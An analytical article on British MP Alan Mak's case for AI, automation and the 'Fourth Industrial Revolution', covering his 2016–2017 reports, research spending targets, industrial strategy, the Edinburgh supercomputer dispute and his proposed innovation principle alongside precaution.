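# Alan Mak on Automation, AI and the Fourth Industrial Revolution

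## What Mak means by the Fourth Industrial Revolution

Alan Mak, a British Conservative politician, has been the Member of Parliament for Havant, in Hampshire, since 2015. Since 2016 he has argued that Britain should lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and automation, retrain the workers whose jobs change, and use new technology to improve public services. He usually makes this case using the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution", or 4IR, which Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, made popular in 2015 and 2016.

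Mak began his career as a corporate lawyer in the City of London, ran a small business and invested in several technology start-ups. He wrote most of his work on the 4IR as a backbencher, before he held the relevant offices. He spent two months as a junior Treasury minister in 2022 and was minister for industry and economic security from March to July 2024. In opposition he was shadow science and technology secretary from November 2024 to July 2025, when he returned to the backbenches.

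His main texts fall within about fifteen months. On 8 September 2016 he opened a Commons debate on the 4IR, and Parallel Parliament (2016) reprints the official record. In October he founded an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on the subject, an informal body of MPs and peers with no official powers. He then wrote a report, *Masters of the Revolution* (2016), for the Free Enterprise Group of Conservative MPs, with the backing of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. The trade body techUK (2016) attended the report's launch on 14 November and recorded that the Business Secretary, Greg Clark, welcomed the main recommendations. IBTimes UK's *Can robots and politics mix* dates the APPG's formal launch, with the Chancellor Philip Hammond, to 20 March 2017.

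In October 2017 Mak and Schwab co-wrote an article in The Times, *Time to lead a new industrial revolution* (2017), published on the day both men addressed the APPG. A week later Mak began a five-part series on ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative supporters, and by the end of the year he had turned it into a pamphlet, *Getting to the Future First* (2017). He returned to the theme there in 2019 with three articles on "Conservatism 4.0".

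Mak takes his history from Schwab, who counted three earlier revolutions and expected the coming transformation to be "unlike anything humankind has experienced before" (Schwab 2016). Mak's version adds dates and is nearly identical in the report and the pamphlet.

| Revolution | Mak's date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First | Late 1700s | Water and steam power mechanised production; railways and more reliable shipping improved trade |
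| Second | Late 1800s | Electricity allowed mass production; wired and wireless communication spread |
| Third | 1970s | Electronics and computing took automation further; digital communication led to the internet |
| Fourth | 2000s onwards | "Cyber-physical systems" join digital technology and AI to machines and people; robotics, 3D printing and synthetic biology advance |

Mak is less consistent about where Britain stands on this timeline. In the 2016 debate he placed the country "on the cusp" of the 4IR, although he also dated the fusion of technologies from the turn of the century. A year later, in the pamphlet, he described the 4IR as "already happening". The term also combines three claims that could each be true without the others: that technologies are merging, that change is faster than before, and that all this is a break with the digital age.

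### Merging, speed and a break with the past

Mak gives most weight to the merging of technologies. He wrote in the report that the 4IR is unique because digital, biological, chemical and physical technologies are converging, as opposed to progressing within separate sectors. One of his examples is a boiler that monitors itself, detects a fault, contacts the gas company for an engineer and orders the spare part in advance. This combines a heating appliance, sensors, a network connection and a repair service in one product, but it merges only physical and digital technologies. As a biological example, he cited Lotus Cars and a fuel that genetically modified bacteria make from farm waste, but this has no digital part. Neither example shows that merging is new. A steam locomotive also combined several technologies, and in Mak's own timeline the internet grew out of both computing and communications.

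Mak's claim about speed is bolder. He wrote in the pamphlet that Gutenberg's printing press took centuries to have its full effect and the second and third revolutions took decades, whereas the 4IR is "lightning fast". But the factory he describes in most detail took 25 years to change. Siemens turned its plant at Amberg in Germany into a "smart factory" with almost 75 per cent automation, and by Mak's account productivity rose by almost 1,000 per cent while the workforce stayed the same size. That is roughly 10 per cent a year, which is remarkable for a single plant, but the change still took decades, as he says the second and third revolutions did. Siemens also started in the early 1990s, before Mak's own date for the 4IR.

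His forecasts also changed. In the ConservativeHome series, Mak imagined a factory where a sensor finds a faulty machine by comparing it with its digital history, and an AI system then calls a human engineer. He said this was "only around a decade away". In the pamphlet, weeks later, he said the same factory was "only a few years away" and didn't explain the change. AI itself could still develop quickly, because software can spread much faster than companies can rebuild factories, and Mak's term covers both.

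Mak argues that the Fourth Industrial Revolution is a break with the digital age because the third revolution only digitised information, while networks, large data sets and AI now let computers manage production and supply. His example is a fully automated factory that needs only energy and raw materials to run around the clock. But computers were controlling production well before 2000, and Mak's own timeline dates this to the 1970s. The new element would be software that makes decisions people used to make, such as which fault matters and which part to order. In 2016 Mak called such a factory "conceivable", and even in his 2017 scenario a person does the repair. This looks like an extension of the digital age that might in time become a break with it.

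Others do not count a fourth revolution. James Heappey, a Conservative who spoke in the 2016 debate, cited the American writer Jeremy Rifkin, who regards the present change as still the third revolution. Moll (2021), in *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, drew up criteria from the history of the first revolution and concluded that there is no fourth.

### The 2016 debate and the minister's reply

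Mak obtained his debate from the Backbench Business Committee, which gives Commons time to subjects that backbenchers propose. Motions passed in these debates do not bind the government. In his motion, Mak asked the House to acknowledge that the UK was in a strong position to take advantage of the 4IR, and to welcome the World Economic Forum's view that fusing physical, digital and biological technologies can promote growth. He also noted the contribution of small and medium-sized businesses and called on the government to "continue introducing and supporting" policies that would keep the UK at the forefront. Peter Kyle, the Labour MP for Hove, seconded the motion. Eight years later, Kyle was science secretary and Mak was his shadow.

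The House agreed to the motion without a vote. The motion had real cross-party goodwill, but it also gave MPs little to vote against, because it named no particular policy and asked ministers only to carry on. Several MPs supported it while warning about jobs. Mak told the Chamber he believed this was its first debate on the topic. In *Britain can lead the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an article for PoliticsHome the same day, he called it the "first ever" without qualification, and he has repeated that description since.

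Jesse Norman, the junior business minister who replied, shared Mak's aims but disliked the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Echoing Voltaire's joke that the Holy Roman Empire was neither holy, nor Roman, nor an empire, he worried that the 4IR was "neither the fourth nor particularly industrial, and not a revolution". He pointed out that historians still dispute whether the first industrial revolution was caused by access to good coal, the spread of trade, habits of thrift and tolerance, or science. He cited Adam Smith's principle that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise, and suggested that change in 2016 came from the same sources as always, namely bigger markets, technological innovation, better materials and the human appetite for risk. The previous government had built its industrial strategy on eight named technologies, from satellites to agricultural science,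 and Norman thought this was better than "talking airily in terms of revolutions".

Norman then turned to the American economist Robert Gordon, whose view is more damaging to Mak than Norman's own. Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that the transformative inventions came between 1870 and 1970. Someone born when Disraeli was Prime Minister who lived to see Edward Heath in office would have seen cars and aircraft replace horses, and the arrival of electric light, indoor plumbing and cures for infectious diseases. Since then, in Norman's summary, there have been upgrades rather than breakthroughs, resulting in low growth and low productivity.

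Mak's boiler fits Gordon's idea of an upgrade rather well, since the house already had heating. Driverless cars and personalised medicine, also on Mak's list, are better candidates for a breakthrough, but in 2016 they were mostly prospects. Gordon's evidence predates the recent advances in AI, so it cannot establish how they will affect growth.

Norman said he did not share Gordon's pessimism, because what matters is imagination, energy, the capacity for risk and the ability to work. This is more a statement of confidence than a rebuttal, since people presumably had those qualities after 1970 too. He cited two projects with which he had a personal connection: a new engineering university in Hereford and a flat-pack vehicle, designed by his father, that three people could assemble in a day. He said the vehicle showed that great innovation does not require high technology. He also described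 government support for small manufacturers, including about £300 million of investment over five years through a network centre where firms try out advanced equipment. He concluded that the government wanted to lead this revolution, "whether it be the third or the fourth".

In his New Statesman article *Britain must lead the fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), Mak counted Norman's reply among the positive signals from government but did not mention the scepticism in it.

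Most of Mak's programme could go ahead without the 4IR label. Faster broadband, more research spending and adult training answer particular needs, and ministers could adopt any of them on those grounds. The eight-technologies policy had already put public money into robotics, synthetic biology and big data without using the label. Officials would, however, have to redefine or drop proposals that need the category to decide who qualifies, such as a fund for "convergent" technologies or fast-track visas for "4IR workers". The programme would also lose some of its urgency, because the claim of unprecedented speed makes delay look so harmful.

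### Whether the change is inevitable

In the 2016 debate Mak told MPs that technology and its disruption were "not an external force over which we have no control", and that they had a duty to help guide its evolution. In the 2017 pamphlet he wrote that it is "impossible to resist the rise of the machines". These statements conflict as written, but they can fairly be reconciled. Perhaps no single country can stop the technologies from arriving, since, as Mak argues, somebody else will develop them if Britain does not, but Britain could still choose the terms on which it adopts them. This seems to be what he and Schwab meant in The Times by "leading it, not being shaped by it". He also calls in the pamphlet for rules on driverless cars and personal data, which would be pointless if governments could not influence how technology is used.

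That reading fits the technologies as a whole better than particular uses of them. In the same pamphlet, Mak attacks the banning of Uber in London and Labour's interest in taxing robots. If public authorities can ban a service or tax a machine, resistance is possible, and his real objection is that it sacrifices too much growth and trade. He may be right, but this economic judgement needs evidence case by case, and calling resistance "impossible" doesn't provide it.

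The economist Jamie Morgan found a similar slide in the wider literature on the 4IR. *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism* (Morgan, 2019) examines work by the World Economic Forum and by consultancies including Deloitte and PwC, all three of which Mak cites. Morgan writes that this literature reaches a "quasi-determinism", though nobody in it sets out to defend technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Experts judge which tasks machines could perform, and modellers turn those judgements into percentages of jobs. The percentages leave out laws, institutions and employers' choices, yet they make the future seem settled. Governments then leave the outcome mainly to markets, and workers are expected to adapt. Morgan sums up the message as "the future is coming, so you better get used to it". He does not deny that the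 technology has new potential, but in a later essay in Down To Earth, *Technology can deny work to a population or it can liberate them*, he adds that this does not necessarily mean a 4IR has begun.

Much of the critique fits Mak. He told IBTimes UK that government had "a limited role to play" as an enabler, funder and champion, and should not be a planner. But he also wants new public institutes and a regular review of the nation's skills, so he would not leave everything to the market. Morgan complained that Britain had hardly any public deliberation on the subject, and the APPG at least attempted some. Mak invited all sectors to take part, naming the media, business, academia and investors, but not trade unions.

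Morgan's claim that such talk makes the public passive has weaker support. He cites surveys in which British and American respondents feel unprepared for technological change, but these do not show that the 4IR literature made them feel that way. In *Hype, Profit, Labor and Agency*, Lilly Irani argues more specifically that talk of inevitable automation discourages workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, from demanding better wages or conditions. If she is right, a politician who calls automation irresistible weakens workers' position in bargaining over it, whether he means to or not. Mak's 2016 wording avoids that problem. It also suits his programme better, since nearly everything he proposes assumes that governments can influence how the technology develops.

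## Why Mak says Britain must lead, and what he wants government to do

Mak's economic argument is that countries are racing to develop and use the new technologies, and that those that move first will gain a lasting advantage. He says Britain starts from a strong position, and he therefore wants the government to act now, before rival countries pull ahead.

His main evidence for a race is that other governments are investing. In the pamphlet Mak points to "Made in China 2025", Beijing's programme for upgrading its industry with AI, robotics and 3D printing. This shows that governments compete, but not that one country's gain is another's loss. Mak wants Britain to have an early "comparative advantage", the economist's term for what a country does well compared with the other things it could do. Every country has one in something, and countries gain by trading with each other. In the 2016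 report, Mak comes close to explaining why some countries would still lose the race. Places that specialise, such as Silicon Valley or the City of London, build up expertise and grow faster. If AI companies cluster in the same way, the first country to host them might keep them for a long time.

Mak's evidence of British strength is mixed. In the report he lists a trusted legal system, leading universities, good access to capital and the largest internet economy in the G20 as a share of GDP. But he also cites Barclays' finding that British manufacturers used barely more robots than the global average, and a Commons committee's conclusion that Britain trailed its competitors in robotics funding, skills and leadership. He names four British AI companies, DeepMind, VocalIQ, SwiftKey and Magic Pony, which Google, Apple, Microsoft and Twitter had bought. He takes this as proof that Britain is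 a great place to start and grow such companies, though the fact that all four were sold makes it weaker evidence that they can grow there.

### The Emperor's letter

To show how long an advantage can last, Mak cites a 1793 letter in which the Qianlong Emperor of China told George III that he had "no use for your country's manufactures". Mak says China was then the world's largest economy and had invented paper, porcelain and the compass. It turned inward while Britain industrialised, and the balance of global power shifted for the next 200 years. Mak concludes that countries that fall behind "will feel the consequences for centuries to come".

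The example supports adopting technology promptly much better than it supports inventing it first. As Mak tells it, the Emperor's mistake was to refuse goods that others had made, and China could have bought or copied them without inventing anything. Its own record of invention did not protect it. Mak himself writes that inaction is disastrous whatever "early advantages a country might enjoy", which is in tension with his argument that early advantages last. China has since recovered, "in dramatic style" as Mak puts it, largely by using technologies that other countries had developed. Japan and South Korea, which he presents as today's leaders in research, also industrialised long after Britain.

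The letter also says little about timing. Rejecting industrial technology for generations is very different from adopting AI two or three years after the United States. In a separate article, *What can we learn from the Qing Dynasty for the tech revolution*, Mak adds that China had not yet been forced to compete in innovation. If so, isolation caused China's decline, and Britain is a poor comparison because it trades and competes so much.

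Slow adoption of new technology is a problem in Britain, as Mak acknowledges. In *The Industrial Strategy is a bold vision for economic renewal* (2017), he reported that a third of British companies had seen no rise in productivity this century, and that a fifth of small and medium-sized firms still used, or expected to use, fax machines to sell their products. *Industrial strategy for the few?*, from the centre-left think tank IPPR, finds the same problem in retail and other low-wage services, where British firms are much less productive than their European equivalents. Mak wants other regions to copy LCR 4.0, a Liverpool programme that helps small manufacturers take up new technology, but the largest sums in his plans are for research.

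### The main proposals

Mak made 20 recommendations in 2016 and fewer in 2017. He wanted regional investment funds to spread growth beyond London and the South East. Each would cover the area of one or more Local Enterprise Partnerships (LEPs), the bodies in which businesses and councils planned local growth. The funds would lend to companies or buy shares in them, and could also pay for science parks and grants.

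In 2017 he also proposed a national Emerging Technologies Investment Fund, which would invest alongside private backers in companies bringing inventions to market. His model was a London fund, created when Boris Johnson was mayor, that used £14 million of public money to attract £64 million of private money. That is about £4.60 for every public pound, but Mak does not estimate how much of the private money would have been invested anyway. He wanted to pay for the national fund with money that ministers had already allocated to two existing funds, so other projects would presumably have received less.

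The National Institute for AI and Robotics would put researchers and companies on one site to work on late-stage research and commercial products. Mak hoped it would attract investment the way the City of London does in finance. In 2016 he credited the robotics part of the idea to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, the research councils and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. He also wanted fast-track visas for highly skilled workers in these technologies, whatever immigration system Britain chose after Brexit.

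Mak proposes that government should "buy British", with Israel as the model, and that each department should publish what it has done each year to support British innovation. He argues that Britain already "pushes" new technology by funding research but does too little to "pull" it through by providing buyers. A first large customer can matter a great deal to a small company. But Mak also wants British companies to sell to foreign governments, which would buy less from Britain if they favoured their own suppliers too. He doesn't explain how much extra a department should pay for a British product, or what it should do when a foreign one is better.

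### Research spending at 3 per cent of GDP

The most expensive proposal was to raise research and development spending to 3 per cent of GDP by 2030. On Mak's figures, Britain spent £31.6 billion in 2015, or 1.68 per cent of GDP, against an average of 2.4 per cent across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Reaching 3 per cent that year would have taken about £56 billion, some £25 billion more than Britain spent.

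Mak wanted the state to raise its own spending from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of GDP by 2027, which would have supplied less than £4 billion. Businesses and other non-public sources would have had to find the remaining £21 billion or so, nearly doubling their spending from 1.18 to 2.3 per cent of GDP. Mak acknowledged that the private sector "needs to step up". He proposed that government and business draw up a "RoadMap", and had earlier suggested more generous tax relief, but he did not estimate how much extra spending either would produce. The target therefore depended mostly on decisions that ministers do not make. It was also not distinctively Conservative, since, as Mak acknowledged, Labour had promised 3 per cent by 2030 at the June 2017 election.

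*Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) puts spending at £79.4 billion in 2024, or 2.71 per cent of GDP. The rise from 1.68 to 2.71 per cent does not measure growth in research, because the ONS has redeveloped its figures for businesses and universities, with full effect from 2022. The new release leaves out earlier years, and the culture department, DCMS, also warns that changes to the business survey's sample and method prevent direct comparison with years before 2022. If the old method missed spending that the new one catches, the gap Mak described in 2017 was smaller than it appeared.

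Within the new series the share has slipped slightly from the 2.73 per cent that the campaign group CaSE gives for 2022 in *Overall R&D investment increased in cash and real terms in 2024*. On the 2024 figures, reaching 3 per cent would take roughly another £8.5 billion a year. NCUB's *UK R&D spending rises to £79.4bn in 2024 but recovery remains fragile* puts the OECD average at 2.72 per cent, so Britain now roughly matches the average that Mak said it trailed. It remains behind Japan, the United States and Germany.

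### Picking winners

Mak wrote in 2016 that government should not be "picking winners", and in 2017 that picking winners had failed British industry in the 1970s. He wanted the state to provide good conditions, such as skilled workers and modern infrastructure, and then step back. Yet he has always named the technologies he wants it to fund. The 2016 report proposes a research centre for vaccines and biosecurity, funded from the overseas aid budget. One of the two sites he suggested was the south coast, where his constituency is. By 2021, in *Industrial strategy. Focus narrowly and don't spread thinly*, he wanted ministers to concentrate investment on AI and robotics, life sciences, fusion, space and quantum technology.

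These positions are compatible if "winners" means companies. A government can back a field without backing a particular firm, and choosing AI is less risky than choosing a carmaker because AI has uses in so many industries. Private co-investors would also help make the choices for Mak's fund. But the fund would still have to select companies, and money spent on fusion is not available for anything else. Campbell and Atkins, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, cite a useful distinction between support for chosen sectors and "horizontal" support, which helps all businesses. Mak's broadband plans count as horizontal support, unlike his AI institute. Campbell and Atkins also describe the government's "sector deals" with particular industries as rather ad hoc. Mak welcomed the deals and said the early ones showed that they work, but he wrote this two days after the White Paper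 came out, when there was little to judge them by.

His best example of success, the Covid-19 vaccine programme he praised in the 2021 article, itself involved picking. Officials narrowed more than 120 candidates down to the seven most promising. But this still spread the risk over several candidates, and clinical trials showed within months which ones worked, whereas fusion has no such quick test.

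### ARM, Uber and Amazon

In the 2016 debate, Stephen Kinnock, the Labour MP for Aberavon, who had once worked for the World Economic Forum, worried about who would own the gains. He objected to the sale of the British chip designer ARM to SoftBank of Japan, arguing that research funding is not enough if Britain lets its "crown jewels" go abroad. Kevin Hollinrake, a Conservative, pointed out that the British company Micro Focus had just announced it was buying a large Hewlett Packard business, and asked whether Britain should be able to buy companies abroad but not sell them. Kinnock replied that he wanted an enforceable national interest clause in company law to replace case-by-case campaigns.

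Mak did not address this in his closing speech, but the report contains a partial answer. In the report, he complained that too many British entrepreneurs find it easier "to sell-up rather than scale-up", and cited an estimate that the shortage of growing companies could cost the economy £225 billion in the long run. He proposed lower taxes, lighter regulation and more help with finance. These might keep a young company independent for longer, but they would not have stopped the sale of ARM, which was already a world-class business. Meeting the 3 per cent target would not answer Kinnock either, because the official statistics count research done in Britain regardless of who owns the company.

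Hollinrake also worried about small firms. He said that Uber began by connecting passengers with drivers but planned to replace the drivers with autonomous vehicles and so control the whole service. He thought Amazon could do the same to the small businesses that deliver its parcels. In earlier industrial revolutions, small firms could find work repairing the looms, but he could not see an equivalent this time. He wanted tax rules and other policies that would keep competition fair without stopping the technology. James Heappey suggested that cheaper energy, transport and communications could make it easier for small companies to enter a market.

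Mak's closest answer is Dream 3D, a start-up in his constituency that sells 3D printers and trains people to use them, and whose customers included Rolls-Royce and Pinewood Studios. Its work is a fair modern version of repairing the looms, and it shows that some small firms will find new work. But the example doesn't address the power of a platform over the firms that depend on it. None of Mak's 20 recommendations deals with competition law or the taxation of multinationals, and his concern about Uber and Amazon was that regulators might hold them back.

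### What the government adopted in 2017

The Budget and the Industrial Strategy White Paper of November 2017 contained a good deal that Mak had asked for.

| Mak's proposal | Government position in November 2017 | Others who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| R&D at 3% of GDP by 2030 | A target of 2.4%, the OECD average | Labour had promised 3%; business groups wanted more investment |
| A regional industrial strategy from every LEP | Local Industrial Strategies | Mak names nobody else |
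| Full-fibre broadband and 5G | Funding for both | Hollinrake and other MPs in the 2016 debate |
| Emerging Technologies Investment Fund | Not adopted; Mak asked for it in the next Budget | London already had a similar fund |
| National Institute for AI and Robotics | Money for AI, but Mak does not mention an institute | A Commons committee and the research councils, for robotics |

Mak claimed some of the credit, writing that he had been "pushing for" higher research spending over the past year and that the government had "backed my call" for Local Industrial Strategies. He had access to ministers. Parallel Parliament's *Industrial Strategy Consultation* (2017) records that when Greg Clark launched the consultation on the strategy in January 2017, Mak asked him in the Commons to keep supporting British leadership of the 4IR. In the pamphlet, Mak thanks the Chancellor, the Business Secretary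 and their officials for the time they spent discussing ideas with him. Paul Goodman, the editor of ConservativeHome, wrote in the foreword that Mak had been knocking on the door of the industrial strategy and that ministers had "opened it just a bit".

So many others were asking for more research spending and better broadband that Mak's influence on those policies can't be singled out. His strongest claim to influence is on Local Industrial Strategies, because the policy closely resembles his proposal, but he offers no evidence beyond his own statement. He may have had more effect on the government's language. Philip Hammond spoke of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" at the Conservative conference in October 2016, a month after Mak's debate. But it had also been the theme of that year's World Economic Forum meeting in Davos, so Hammond could easily have picked up the phrase there.

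### The AI plan and the cancelled supercomputer

In January 2025 Mak was making the case from the opposition benches. Kyle, by then science secretary, presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January and accepted all 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur. Kyle promised to increase Britain's public computing capacity for AI twentyfold by 2030, to create "AI growth zones" with faster planning and better access to power, and to support British AI companies. Much of this resembles what Mak wanted in 2017.

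Mak's reply, in the record published by Parallel Parliament (2025), was almost entirely hostile. He thanked Clifford but said the plan was late, had no new funding and was full of "Labour gobbledegook". He asked whether the AI industry would have enough energy, and objected to higher National Insurance, a payroll tax that he said cost £900 a year for each technology worker. He also complained that Labour was creating two more public bodies, although his own earlier plans had included a leadership council for robotics, a standing commission on AI and a national advisory council. He mocked "clusters" as jargon, but in 2017 he had described his AI institute as a "physical innovation cluster".

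Kyle answered that Mak had praised Clifford and then attacked Clifford's own report, but he did not give the date Mak had requested for the spending plans. The next day, Mak wrote in *Labour is squandering Britain's lead on the AI revolution*, published in City AM, that the plan lacked "concrete actions, funding and metrics for success". He was right about funding at that point. But Kyle had named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first growth zone, which is a concrete action, and the twentyfold increase by 2030 is a metric. In July, a minister told Mak, in an answer collected in Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Mak*, that the spending review had set aside £2 billion for AI up to 2029–30, including enough for the twentyfold expansion.

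The sharpest dispute was about an exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. The Conservatives had announced one for Edinburgh, and Labour cancelled it soon after taking office in July 2024. Mak said the new government had cut £1.3 billion from the supercomputer and from the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power. On his website, he said £500 million of this was for the research resource, which leaves £800 million for the supercomputer. Kyle told him, "That project never existed, because the money never existed." He said the Conservatives had promised the machine without allocating funds, and called this a "fraud" on scientists.

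Mak and Kyle were partly arguing about different things. Ministers can announce a project before the Treasury has budgeted for it, and cancelling such a project breaks a promise without cutting allocated money. Mak did not show, in the Commons or in City AM, that the money had been allocated. Kyle offered no documents either, and an unfunded promise is not in itself a fraud. Labour could have chosen to find the money either way. Tracy Gilbert, a Labour MP from Edinburgh, accepted that the government had been forced to cancel unfunded projects, but asked Kyle to revive the exascale plan within six months. He replied that any machine he announced would be "fully costed" and "fully funded".

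The government is now backing a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the beam that completed the frame of its building. *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), published by EPCC, the university centre that will run the machine, describes it as "set to be the UK's most powerful". The service is expected to start in the first quarter of 2028, according to the centre's autumn newsletter (EPCC, 2026). The centre is still choosing a supplier and will not know the full specification until it has chosen one, so it is too early to compare the machine with the one Labour cancelled.

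Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) reports that ministers also announced a new £750 million for a national AI supercomputer in June 2026, as part of an AI Hardware Plan. The Russian newspaper AiF's *Великобритания создаст национальный суперкомпьютер для ИИ за 750 млн фунтов* (2026) places it at the University of Edinburgh and gives 2030 as the date. The later date suggests this is a second machine, though it could be a further stage of the first. Mak was right that British science needed a large public computer in Edinburgh, and the government now agrees, but researchers will have waited more than three years after the cancellation before they can use one.

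## Regulation, AI ethics and copyright

Mak argues that money alone will not make Britain a leader in new technology, because regulators can keep a good invention off the market. He has mainly criticised the precautionary principle, under which regulators may restrict a product or technology before anyone has proved that it causes harm.

### What the precautionary principle requires

*The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, lists three conditions for using the principle. Authorities must identify a possible harm, evaluate the available scientific data, and establish how much uncertainty remains. They may then act, for example by withdrawing a product from sale, but the measure must be proportionate. They must also examine the benefits and drawbacks of acting and not acting, and review their decision as the science develops.

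According to the summary, consumers usually bear the burden of proving that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. When authorities invoke the principle, they may require the producer of any other product to prove that it is safe, but only case by case.

Mak describes a stricter precautionary principle than the European Commission does. In the 2016 report he wrote that inventors must prove an invention harmless wherever "some risk exists", and summed up the message as "if in doubt, don't innovate". In the 2017 pamphlet he added that the principle does not require regulators to weigh risks against benefits. He is right about the burden of proof for medicines, but not for products in general. The Commission wrote in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) that reversing the burden of proof "cannot be made a general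 rule". It also told decision-makers to examine benefits and costs, which contradicts Mak's second claim. He does have a point about how regulators weigh the two, since the Commission added that protecting health comes before economic considerations.

Regulators may also apply the principle badly, and most of Mak's examples are complaints of this kind. He cites David Willetts, his predecessor as MP for Havant, who as science minister criticised an EU ban on the chemical bisphenol A in babies' bottles because he thought the exposure was too low to be a real risk. If he was right, the principle's own tests of evidence and proportionality should have prevented the ban. The same reasoning applies to genetically modified crops, which Mak says repeated scientific assessments have found safe. These cases support applying the principle properly at least as well as they support dropping it.

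### From shelving the principle to balancing it

In 2016 Mak wanted Britain to drop the EU's precautionary principle. In his report, he at first objected only to "over-reliance" on the principle, but went on to say that Britain should "leave behind" the principle as a guide to new technology. In *Shelve the EU's anti-innovation precautionary principle*, a City AM article published the day his report was launched, Mak (2016) called for "abandoning" it. In *Britain needs a smart state, not big government*, he proposed doing so through the Great Repeal Bill, the planned law on leaving the EU.

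By November 2017 Mak wanted to keep the precautionary principle. He wrote in the Daily Telegraph that, used sensibly, it could protect people against "future thalidomide scandals", a reference to the drug that caused severe birth defects. He proposed a British Innovation Principle to sit "alongside – rather than replacing" it. Mak did not mention his earlier position in the article or the pamphlet. He wrote that having both principles would signal that Britain was not abandoning health and safety standards, a charge he had left himself open to with his 2016 wording.

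Mak cited a letter in which 12 chief executives of multinational companies had asked the President of the European Commission for a European innovation principle. The EU did introduce one, according to *A British Innovation Principle* (2021), published by the IEA, the think tank that had backed Mak's 2016 report.

Mak's version would legally require every public body, when considering a policy or regulatory decision, to assess the effect on innovation "as a driver for jobs and growth" alongside any risks. Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless car that has performed well in dry weather but has hardly been driven in snow, so the regulator doesn't know how reliably it would detect pedestrians in snow. Under the precautionary principle, the regulator could demand more tests or approve the car for dry weather only. Mak's version would also require it to consider the harm delay could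 cause, including any crashes the car might have prevented.

Mak's proposed duty would also require the regulator to assess how its decision would affect investment, jobs and the development of the technology. The regulator could still refuse approval, because Mak does not say how much weight innovation should carry. He also proposed an independent Innovation Commission to scrutinise regulations and test the balance between risk and reward.

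The main objection is that this could weaken protection just when the harm is uncertain. The car company can supply figures for jobs and investment, but nobody can yet say how many people would be injured in snow, so a regulator might give the known benefits too much weight. Opponents of looser rules already feared that Brexit would erode precaution. *APPG Briefing Precautionary Principle*, a paper for parliamentarians, warned that precaution might be "lost altogether" as Britain took over EU law. This was partly because ministers could narrow it through statutory instruments, which Parliament might not fully scrutinise.

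The Chemical Industries Association, a trade body, replies that the two principles do not conflict because the safety of employees, customers and the environment comes first. Mak similarly wrote that his principle must not become "a backdoor for lowering standards". This answers the objection if safety does come first, but then the new duty would change few decisions, mainly those between options that are about equally safe. The IEA wanted the innovation principle to have "equivalent weight" to precaution, which would change more decisions, but the objection would then apply in full.

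Mak's duty did not become law in the form he proposed. In 2021 the IEA still recommended a British Innovation Principle and suggested a legal duty on regulators, but not a general one on ministers. The nearest equivalent is Labour's Regulating for Growth Bill, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *King's Speech implications for UK regulated companies and their investors* (2026) dates to the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Regulation action plan progress report July 2026* (2026), the Bill would strengthen an existing Growth Duty by requiring regulators to actively support economic growth alongside their core responsibilities. It would also create "sandbox" powers to let companies test new products safely before a wider launch.

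The government's assurances about the Bill resemble Mak's. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026) quotes the government's statement that the Bill "is not about deregulation" and that regulators must continue to put their core duties first. The Bill was still only planned in July 2026. It would bind regulators, whereas Mak wanted to bind every public body.

In May 2025, Mak asked whether joint research programmes with the EU would require Britain to follow EU rules on gene editing and the precautionary principle. The answer, which Beyond the Vote reprints, described a planned agreement on agrifood trade but did not address his question.

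### Ethics, public trust and digital rights

Mak has never argued that new technology should have no rules. In the 2016 report, he wrote that concerns about privacy and safety "should be addressed, not ignored", so that they do not dominate the debate and hold back useful products. His reason is largely practical, since people who distrust driverless cars are unlikely to accept them on the roads.

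He gave ethics more attention in the pamphlet. He noted that a new billboard at Piccadilly Circus would use concealed cameras to track cars and pedestrians, which brought the internet's targeted advertising into the street. He expected rules on collecting and using data to matter as much as trade union rules and limits on working time. But he did not propose a specific rule, such as requiring the billboard's owner to obtain consent.

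He was similarly brief about driverless cars. He cited the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. In his version, a full car must either kill a child who has stepped into the road or swerve and probably injure its passengers. He said regulators would need a framework for such choices, but not what the car should do. His example is easier than the original, because most people would accept probable injuries to prevent a death. It would be harder if swerving were likely to kill the passengers, and people might not buy a car designed to do that.

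Mak reported that two-thirds of large British businesses had faced cyber-attacks in 2015. He described how attackers had used internet-connected devices to take down websites, including Twitter and Spotify. This complicates his enthusiasm for smart boilers and fridges, since each is another device to protect. He wanted government, industry and universities to work together on the problem, but did not propose a minimum security standard for the devices.

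Mak supported the Commons Science and Technology Committee's recommendation for a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, to examine the technology's social, ethical and legal implications. He thought it "vital" to start developing principles, but wanted ministers to resist "aggressive limits on innovation". He quoted techUK's warning that too much regulation at this stage could stifle the industry, and argued that other countries would not hesitate. He cited the old rule that a man with a red flag must walk in front of early cars. That rule was excessive, but cars did later need speed limits and driving tests. Mak does not explain how a government would know when AI needed comparable rules.

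Chi Onwurah, an electrical engineer who spoke for Labour in the 2016 debate, wanted legislation sooner. Hansard's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Debate* (2016) records her warning that data was the lifeblood of the "internet of things", the network of connected devices, and that "we have no legislative framework for that". She had heard that a dating app had tuned its matching algorithm to favour short relationships because these made more money. Its users could not check whose interests the algorithm served. She called for "a new set of digital rights" and asked who owns a person's data and identity.

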